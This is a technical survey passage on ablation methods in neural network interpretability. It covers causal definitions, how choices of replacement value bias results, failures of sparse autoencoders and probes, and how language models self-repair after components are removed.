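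Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, propose testing a possible cause while holding a rival cause off. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. If the second match had not been lit, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, the second does too. In the separate model with B held off, the margin is 1 with A and −2 without A, so A is a cause of the right answer by this test.

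Without a further restriction, the method would also count preempted backups as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw. Halpern and Pearl exclude Billy's throw by requiring that the outcome still occur when other facts are returned to their actual values. One of those facts is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw fails the test. B fails the same test in the backup model, because the margin is −2 when A is off and B's contribution is returned to its actual value of zero.

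Halpern's 2015 version allows researchers to freeze other variables only at their actual values. It still identifies A as the cause in the backup model, because removing A while B stays at zero flips the answer. This procedure is close to measuring A's direct effect. In the separate model, however, the answer stays right when A is removed and B is frozen at its actual contribution of 3. A and B therefore count as a cause only together, and each is "part of a cause".

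Halpern adds that a more detailed description of the outcome can change what counts as a cause. If two sources of fire make a forest burn more intensely than one, and the model includes the intensity, each source can count as a cause. Similarly, in the separate model, A is a cause of the margin being 4 but only part of a cause of the margin being positive.

None of these definitions has settled the matter. Hitchcock (2007) judged that no existing treatment of preemption and overdetermination was entirely satisfactory, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later refinements. One defines a cause as a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the outcome, much as Mackie did.

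### Why single ablations miss causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to neural networks. The argument has four premises:

1. Most causal methods in interpretability change a component and treat it as a cause if the output changes by enough.
2. If two components are each sufficient for an effect, changing only one of them can leave the effect in place.
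3. A search that changes one component at a time will therefore miss both components in a case of overdetermination, and the backup in a case of preemption.
4. Neural networks contain many components with similar effects.

Mueller concludes that these searches probably miss more causes than researchers expect, and that nobody knows how many or what kinds.

The argument is strongest for preemption. Mueller points to the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, and to McGrath and colleagues' results in a larger model. In such cases, a researcher can find the first component with an ordinary ablation, but the backup shows up only after that component is removed. How much the backups restore is a separate question, which researchers answer by measuring self-repair.

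For overdetermination, the second premise holds only when contributions don't simply add up. If they do, removing either one changes the margin. Mueller gives the example of a component whose activation rises steeply when either of two neurons is active and hardly rises further when both are, as in the saturated model. But Mueller concedes that effects in neural networks are often additive and that, at the time of writing, no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Some of the evidence for the fourth premise is indirect. Mueller notes that researchers can prune networks without much loss of performance, but the pruned parts may have been doing very little rather than acting as redundant causes.

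Researchers can still miss additive contributions when they sort components into those that matter and those that don't. Suppose ten components each add 0.6 to a margin and the rest of the model subtracts 2. The margin is 4, and removing any one of the ten leaves 3.4. A method that keeps only components with an effect of at least 1 would discard all ten, although removing them all would flip the answer. Mueller makes this point in reply to the objection that overdetermination is a problem only for all-or-nothing causes. Mueller also responds to the objection that missing a few components is acceptable, arguing that some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, so the omissions could bias the overall picture.

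Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but there are far too many to test. Mueller suggests using more varied inputs and activating components as well as ablating them. For example, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both might help a model name countries. The neurons could look redundant on questions that contain both kinds of term, but questions with only one kind would distinguish them. In the saturated model, ablating A has no effect when B is active. But activating A on an input where neither is active raises the margin from −2 to 4, which shows that A can produce the effect.

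A test can also miss a cause because each step in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder and wouldn't have survived without ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one neuron may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, even though ablating the first barely changes the output.

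Mueller shows the practical consequence in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier circuit for this task included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring that feature's activation instead of the difference between two logits. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the first layer, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The original search had left out these features, which helped explain how the model built the layer-3 feature.

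### Contribution without necessity

Measuring what a component actually contributes may seem to be enough, without showing that the component is necessary. In the separate model, A adds 3 to the margin, whatever B would do in A's absence. Halpern and Pearl discuss a distinction by Hall that supports this view. In one sense of "cause", an effect depends on its cause, and in another, the cause helps to produce the effect. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break in the second sense, even though the bottle would have broken anyway. If the question is how a model computed a particular answer, we may want an account of what produced it.

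However, a contribution can be real without making any overall difference. Halpern describes a case where a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. The drinker survives. Once the coffee is poisoned, the drinker needs the antidote, but without the bodyguard there would have been no poison. A component could likewise add 3 to the margin and cause a later component to subtract 3, so its direct effect would be 3 and its total effect zero. Saying that the component helped the model reach the answer would be misleading without mentioning the subtraction it caused.

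A feature's contribution may also have no single correct value. In the saturated model, A and B act through a later component that adds 6 in total. If we count A first, it accounts for all 6 and B for none, and the reverse is true if we count B first. Splitting the total equally is a convention, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine which convention to use.

The objection is right about claims that a component took part in producing an answer, provided the researcher has measured the contribution and checked for effects that cancel it. It doesn't support claims that the model relies on the component or that removing it will stop the behaviour, which need an ablation where later components can still respond to the change. If the ablation leaves the answer unchanged, the researcher can still report the contribution but should not call the component necessary for that answer.

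### Degeneracy in biology

Biologists face a similar problem when they disable a gene and see no visible effect. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output, and argue that it occurs throughout biology, from genes to populations. *Networked buffering* distinguishes it from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. Degenerate parts perform the same function under some conditions but not others. For example, *Degeneracy* explains that cells can break down glucose through two pathways, which can substitute for each other even though their overall effects on metabolism differ. The mechanisms for retrieving an item from a list are similar, since they usually agree but fail in different places.

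Knockout experiments, in which researchers disable a gene, are also easy to misread. If the animal's behaviour suffers, researchers may conclude that the gene is essential and that there is no degeneracy. If it doesn't, they may conclude that the gene is unimportant or that other components have compensated. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns that both of these common inferences are too simple, partly because biological systems adapt over time.

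Removing a gene from an animal differs from ablating a component of a language model because the animal can adjust as it grows. A healthy adult without the gene may therefore differ from an ordinary adult in other ways too. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ordinary ablation, so later components still apply the same functions, only to altered inputs. Researchers can also run the identical input with and without the ablated component.

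## What an ablation removes and what it puts in place

An ablation removes a component's contribution and replaces it with another value, which later components then use. If the answer changes, the cause may be the lost information, or the replacement value may have disrupted the later components. If the answer stays the same, the information may still have reached them by another route. Researchers therefore need to know what the replacement did and whether the removal was complete before they conclude that a component is necessary or unnecessary.

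### Removing a constant signal

Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 2.4 and 2.6 on every question in a dataset, with an average of 2.5. Its activation adds directly to the margin, and the rest of the model subtracts 1. On a question where the activation is 2.6, three common replacements give these results:

| Replacement | Activation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 |
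| Average over the dataset | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Value from another question | 2.4 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 1.6 |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look necessary, while mean and resample ablation make it look irrelevant. The model needs an activation of about 2.5 to get the answer right, but the activation varies so little across questions that it carries almost no information about which question the model is answering. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons like this in a small Qwen model. Zeroing them cut the margin by 27%, while resampling them barely changed it.

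Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the inputs. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". Its weights were compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One connection gives an attention head the position of each token. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but resampling leaves it intact because the positions are the same for every input.

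An earlier study had included this connection in the correct circuit and tested whether three automatic methods could find that circuit. The methods used resample ablation, which gave no grounds for including the connection. Miller and colleagues removed such connections from the reference circuit and changed two of the methods to ablate connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

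The choice of ablation also affects the faithfulness score of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used resample instead of mean ablation on everything outside the circuit. When they used mean ablation on individual connections at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model produces one name rather than the other.

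### Finding the least damaging replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can harm a model. "Deletion" removes information about the current input. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state it never encountered in training. For example, replacing a head's activation on a question about Paris with its activation on a question about Rome may delete "Paris" and insert "Rome".

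To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with whichever constant does the least damage. For a component A, the optimal constant a* is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with A set to a, ordinary model)

L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the ordinary model's, and the average is over the task's inputs. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better. Resample ablation draws a value at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of them.

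There is no formula for a*, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean activation and uses gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improves.

The measured effect of removing a component can depend heavily on what replaces it. Li and Janson ablated individual attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation increased loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the additional loss under the other three methods to spoofing, because the optimal constant also gives the model no information about the particular input.

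However, optimal ablation may preserve a constant signal that the model needs. In the example with the nearly constant neuron, the best constant would be close to 2.5, and the neuron would again look irrelevant. The different methods therefore answer different questions:

| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Does the behaviour depend on the component's output, including any constant part? |
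| Mean | Average over a dataset | Does the behaviour depend on how the output differs from its average? |
| Resample | Value from another input, chosen at random | Does the behaviour depend on information that distinguishes this input from others? |
| Counterfactual | Value from a matched input with one relevant difference | Does the behaviour depend on information about that difference? |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | How well can the model do without information about the input from this component? |

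### Activations the model never produces

All of these replacements can put a model in an unnatural state. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and some components' activations may never come close to it. The mean can be unnatural too. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, its mean is 2, a value it never takes. An optimal constant may also be a value that the component never produces.

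Resampling a whole component gives it a natural value, but that value may conflict with the rest of the model's activations. The same problem arises when researchers patch only part of a vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all the natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The paper shows that patching coordinates can produce unnatural combinations for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

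Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small when they corrupted the second occurrence of the subject's name. When they swapped in the other name, the name mover heads behaved normally. When they instead added random noise to the name's vector, those heads' average attention to the right name fell from 0.58 to 0.26, not much more than the 0.21 for the other name.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the activations of the heads that tell the name movers which name to avoid. This recovered the whole margin after a name swap (a restored share of 1.04), but only about half of it after added noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted more than the information about who was the subject, so a researcher who used noise could underestimate how much those heads can do.

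An unnatural activation can also produce the expected answer in the wrong way. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. An input has four numbers, x1 to x4, and the network has three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

- unit 1 = 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.5·x4 − 0.5
- unit 2 = x2 − 0.5
- unit 3 = x1 + x2 − x3 − x4

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural inputs in each class. To test whether the difference between the classes controls the answer, we can add the average class A input minus the average class B input, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B input:

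| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to class A, as expected. But the first changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. Similarly, a model could reach the same answer after an ablation through a pathway that it uses only because the replacement is unnatural.

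Unnatural activations aren't always a problem. A change may lie in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, or it may not bear on the claim that researchers are testing. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used methods, including replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate the results.

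Researchers can check how far an intervention moves an activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this check for experiments that altered Gemma 3's stated confidence. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, both within the range of natural variation. In one experiment, patching at a particular token position restored 24.3% of the confidence, while patching at the next position restored none. The patches moved the activations by similar amounts, which is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the effect.

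However, an intervention that stays close to natural activations can still work through an unnatural pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could become active after an intervention. Switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. In a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", the interventions that depended on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones, by two standard measures of distance.

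Liu and Chen therefore developed a test that restricts each MLP neuron in later layers to the range of activations it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. They applied it to the original models, without added pathways, and counted the cases where the margin fell by more than the typical natural margin. These cases made up at most 0.8% of the successful standard interventions for any model and task.

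That result is encouraging, but the test can miss nearly all the successes that depend on added pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of them when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The test also doesn't cover pathways that run through attention or other token positions.

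### Incomplete removal with sparse autoencoders

Even a natural replacement may leave the relevant information in place. One reason, with a sparse autoencoder, is feature splitting. A small autoencoder might have one feature for cities, while a larger one has separate features for European and American cities. Ablating the feature for European cities would have no effect on a sentence about Chicago, but this wouldn't show that the model doesn't use the concept of a city there.

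Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an autoencoder has a general feature for words that begin with "s" and a specific feature for "snake". Both features fit the word "snake", but training can discourage them from being active together by penalising the sum of the activations.

For example, suppose the model represents "snake" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. If all decoder directions also have length 1, the autoencoder could rebuild this vector with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single feature that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single feature has a lower penalty.

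The feature for "snake" has then absorbed the information about the initial letter, and the general feature stays at zero, so ablating it on "snake" does nothing. The model could still use the initial letter, which remains in the activation as part of the specific feature.

Barez and colleagues list splitting, absorption, duplicate features, and instability across training runs among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Duplicates can hide a feature's importance, since ablating one copy leaves the other. Autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values can also find different features, so a feature that proves necessary in one autoencoder might have no equivalent to ablate in another. Researchers can check for this by training a second autoencoder, looking for features with similar decoder directions, and repeating the ablation on them.

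### Copies in other layers, positions and directions

A model can also have the same information in several places. Suppose it represents Rome at the token "Colosseum", and attention heads in layers 12 and 15 both copy this information to the last position. Erasing it at the last position after layer 12 won't stop the head in layer 15 from copying it there again. An MLP layer may also recompute the erased information from what remains.

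One of Zhang and Nanda's experiments suggests that the effects of neighbouring layers can be hard to separate. They corrupted factual prompts with noise in GPT-2 XL, then restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. Restoring five adjacent layers together had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately, possibly because restoring only one layer leaves its neighbours passing on corrupted information. The layers might also perform a step of the computation together. Some of the difference could also come from measuring the effect in probabilities, which don't add as logits do.

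Information can also be spread over several directions in a single activation. To find a direction, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They can then erase the direction the probe uses. If h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1, the result is

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Erasing a direction v sets the activation's component along v to zero, but other directions may still carry the same information. Suppose the average activation for plural nouns minus the average for singular nouns is (2, 1). If the second coordinate is much noisier than the first, a probe may rely almost entirely on the first. Erasing the direction (1, 0) still leaves a difference of (0, 1), which a new probe can use.

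Researchers can keep training new probes and erasing their directions until no linear probe does better than guessing. Even then, a nonlinear layer might recover the property. Suppose singular nouns have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and plural nouns have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each pair split equally. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference in averages to erase. But the product of the two coordinates is always 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural nouns.

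Some of Liu and Chen's results suggest that real models spread information over many directions. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching an activation along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. They first found a direction without restrictions, then excluded it and searched again. They also excluded a number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. In the original Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the new directions had these average success rates:

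| Task | 1 component excluded | 4 excluded | 32 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 30.4% | 27.2% | 1.1% |
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | 32.7% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
| Indirect object | 23.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% |

The test for unnatural activity in later neurons flagged none of the 2,232 successes with one component excluded. Liu and Chen consider this consistent with a genuine signal that extends beyond a few directions. However, they patched the remaining directions instead of erasing the excluded ones, so the success rates don't measure how often the model would still answer correctly after erasing them.

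### Information a model contains but doesn't use

A probe can show that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it. Suppose one coordinate encodes whether a noun is singular or plural, and every later weight applied to that coordinate is zero. A probe could use the coordinate to predict the noun's number perfectly, yet changing the coordinate would have no effect on the output.

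Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property. Researchers erase every direction in which successive linear probes can find the property, then run the rest of the model on the altered activations. If its predictions get worse, the model may have been using the property. For comparison, they also erase the same number of random directions, because removing many directions can damage a model whatever they represent.

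That comparison doesn't rule out every other explanation. If plural nouns often occur with certain topics, erasing number may also erase information about the topic, and the predictions could get worse for that reason. If the predictions stay the same, the model may not use the property, or it may have a nonlinear version that the probes didn't detect, a copy at another token position, or another route to the same answer. A negative result is therefore strongest when researchers also check that the property can't be recovered later in the model.

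### An effect from an unused direction

Patching a direction can lead to the opposite mistake, which is concluding that a model uses a direction when it doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when the patched direction combines two unrelated ones. The first is disconnected, meaning its value differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later components. The second is dormant, meaning its value is the same on both prompts but changing it would affect the output.

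In this invented example, the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. The margin of answer A over answer B is 3 times the second coordinate plus a contribution from the rest of the model, which is 1 on prompt A and -1 on prompt B. The tested direction points equally along both coordinates.

| Intervention | Activation | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, unchanged | (1, 0) | 1 |
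| Prompt B, unchanged | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Prompt B with the whole activation from prompt A | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Prompt B with only the tested direction from prompt A | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Prompt A with the tested direction erased | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

Patching the tested direction makes the model choose answer A, although patching the whole activation changes nothing. The directional patch carries the difference in the first coordinate over into the second, which later components read. Erasing the direction causes the same kind of error. The model then gets prompt A wrong, so the direction looks necessary even though the activation had no effect on the original answer. Patching or erasing each coordinate separately would reveal the mistake, because neither has any effect alone.

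Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. It appeared to represent the positions of the names, although the layer contributes very little to the task. They argue that such directions should be common in MLP layers because a typical layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer's neuron activations therefore have no effect on its output, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions. They consider patches to the residual stream less vulnerable, and they identified one direction there that further experiments suggested genuinely represents position.

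A reply by Wu and colleagues disputed how common the illusion is in practice. Liu and Chen's later experiments give some support to both sides. When they added hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges, distributed alignment search often used those pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, the added pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal was stronger, they did so in at most about 7%. The search can therefore select a pathway the model doesn't use when that pathway is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

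Those figures don't measure how often such pathways occur naturally. In the original models, Liu and Chen found suspicious cases mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, after excluding one principal component and the direction found by the unrestricted search. Of 154 successful interventions on verb agreement, 49 depended on later neurons outside their natural ranges. They regard these only as candidates for the illusion because they could not independently confirm which mechanism the model normally uses.

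Changing the search can reduce the problem. Liu and Chen searched for directions in GPT-2 small with added pathways and penalised those that produced unnatural activations in later MLP layers. On the "he" or "she" task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the added pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they excluded the directions that carried the genuine signal, almost all the remaining successes depended on the added pathways, even with the penalty.

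## How the rest of the model compensates for a removed component

When researchers ablate a component, later components receive altered inputs and may change what they add to the answer. Self-repair is any such change that offsets part of the loss. Its size is the gap between two effects of the ablated component:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Suppose a head's direct effect is to add 3 to the margin, but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.9, which is its total effect. The rest of the model has then made up 2.1, or 70% of the loss.

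*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) applies the same subtraction to the logit of the correct next token. The result can be larger than the head's direct effect, which means the model does better without the head. It can also be negative for a head that normally helps, because later components may do worse without its output. Rushing and Nanda treat that case as downstream breakage rather than repair.

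The subtraction gives the size of the compensation but not its cause. In these two invented models, ablating head H has the same result for different reasons:

| Type of later component | H adds | Later component adds, H intact | Later component adds, H ablated | Everything else adds | Margin, H intact | Margin, H ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 3 | −2.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |

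In the first model, the eraser cancels 70% of whatever H writes, and it has nothing to cancel once H is gone. H therefore raised the margin by only 0.9 overall, so its direct effect overstates its contribution to the answer. In the second model, H did supply 3, and the later component contributed only after H was ablated. This is preemption, and the total effect understates H's contribution. Much of the research on self-repair is about which of these two descriptions fits real models.

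### From one small task to general text

The first well-studied case was in GPT-2 small, where removing all three name movers reduced performance by 5%. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers. One possible cause of these backups is dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

McGrath and colleagues called self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. They found it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout could still encourage self-repair in models trained with it.

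For each of 1,209 factual prompts, researchers ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts. They then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the most likely token now lowered it less. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

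Later attention layers supplied much of the compensation for early ablations, but by the time the ablations reached layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that were subtracting less. The same model therefore has a counterpart to each row of the table above.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads rather than whole layers, and used general text from the Pile, a large training dataset, rather than factual prompts. They tested models of several families and sizes. For their main comparison, they took the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial, and ablating them still lowered the correct token's logit slightly on average.

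For the same head, the amount of compensation also varied widely between tokens, from almost none of the loss to more than all of it. For some heads with substantial direct effects, those effects hardly predicted how far the logit would fall when the head was removed. An average such as "70% repaired" can therefore be a poor estimate for most individual inputs, even if it is accurate over a dataset.

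Rushing and Nanda think partial repair does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. But components near the cut-off could end up on the wrong side of it, and on a narrow task the repair may be complete, as it nearly is for the name movers.

### Backup heads

Rushing and Nanda suggest that a backup head responds to a task that still needs doing. In the indirect-object task, this would happen as follows:

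1. Earlier components write a signal at the last position that a name should be copied there.
2. A name mover reads the signal, copies the name, and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete.
3. A backup head in a later layer reads the second signal and does little.
4. If an ablation removes the name mover's output, the first signal remains without the second, and the backup head copies the name.

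The backup heads sometimes copy names in general text when nothing has been ablated, so they do more than replace ablated heads. In the indirect-object task, they begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which shows that the same input can drive both groups of heads. This swap doesn't isolate a "task complete" signal, because it also removes everything else that the intervening heads and MLP layers had written.

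### Release of copy suppression

Some heads, such as 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, work against the right answer. In a 2023 study called *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues explained how 10.7 works. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, describe the mechanism, which works like this in the indirect-object task:

1. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position.
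2. A later copy-suppression head has "Mary" in its query as a result, and attends back to "Mary" in the sentence.
3. It writes the opposite of "Mary" into the stream, which lowers that name's logit.
4. If the name movers are missing, its query contains less of "Mary". It attends about equally to the two names, so it takes less away from the margin.

Losing this suppression offsets part of the damage, even though no component has taken over from the name movers. If the suppression falls to zero, the offset equals the amount the heads normally subtract. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads normally subtract 0.41 from the margin. Ablating the ten most important retrieval heads, which find the right name and raise its logit, reduced this subtraction by 0.32.

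### Rescaling by the final normalisation layer

Self-repair can occur even when no later head or neuron can change its output. Before the unembedding, the final normalisation layer divides the residual stream vector by a factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. A head that helps to predict the next token often writes in roughly the same direction as other components. Removing its output then shortens the vector and lowers S, so everything that remains in the stream has a larger effect on the model's output.

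For a head with no other components after it, the change in the correct token's logit is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. This can happen because the rescaling applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

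Rushing and Nanda measured the normalisation scale, S, when they ablated a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head had its highest direct effects. S fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Only normalisation could respond to that ablation, because the model's last attention and MLP layers run in parallel.

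One estimate is that, on average across many layers and models, normalisation restores around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. This is a rough indication, because the percentage becomes extreme when the direct effect is small, and each token's value had to be capped between 0% and 100%.

How much rescaling compensates depends on the output measure. The same factor of 1.02 would add only 0.08 to a margin of 4 between two logits. Multiplying both logits by the same positive number can't change which is higher, so rescaling can hide a head's effect on the size of a logit but can't by itself restore a preference that the ablation has reversed.

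### Neurons that had been erasing the signal

McGrath and colleagues found that whole MLP layers reduce the logit of the most likely token, and Rushing and Nanda traced this erasure to individual neurons. A neuron counts as an eraser only if it responds to the earlier component whose output it opposes. If the neuron and the earlier component both responded only to some third component, ablating the earlier component would not change the neuron's opposing output.

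In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head just before the last MLP layer and looked for the neuron in that layer that compensated most on each token. In most cases, that neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only its total effect would have missed the neurons that were lowering it.

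A few neurons often account for much of the compensation, but which neurons these are depends on the text. When one head in Llama-7B was removed, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. For the head in Pythia-160M, the tokens with the most compensation were examined, and no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of them. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and largely cancelled one another, so a short list of compensating neurons leaves out part of the response.

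Ablating a fixed set of neurons along with the head would therefore remove the compensation on some inputs and miss it on others.

### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that there is one. On this account, a component that seems to respond to an ablation was already opposing the ablated signal in the ordinary run, and the ablation only stops that opposition.

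An ordinary ablation can't test this well because it compares only two states. Suppose a later component lowers the margin by 0.8 in the ordinary run and raises it by 0.4 after an intervention. It might have changed in proportion to the loss of signal, or it might have stayed the same until the loss reached a threshold. Intermediate steps would separate the two:

| Dose of the original signal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
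|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if the response is proportional | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Contribution if the response has a threshold at 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Ahmad and colleagues created such steps in a task where a model judges whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then changed these neurons' activations by controlled amounts.

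Let a be a core neuron's ordinary activation on a statement, and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement. The activation at dose λ is

m + λ(a − m)

A dose of 1 is the neuron's ordinary activation, and a dose of −1 is its activation on the partner statement. At a dose of 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

Replacing an activation a with any value v gives a dose of (v − m)/(a − m), where m is the midpoint between the activations on the two statements in a pair. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a complete swap (−1). If the two activations had been 3.5 and 2.5, the dose would have been −6. Zero ablation can therefore do far more than remove the signal, by an amount that depends on the pair.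 Mean ablation gives an average dose close to 0 when the reference set is balanced, but in these experiments the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on some pairs.

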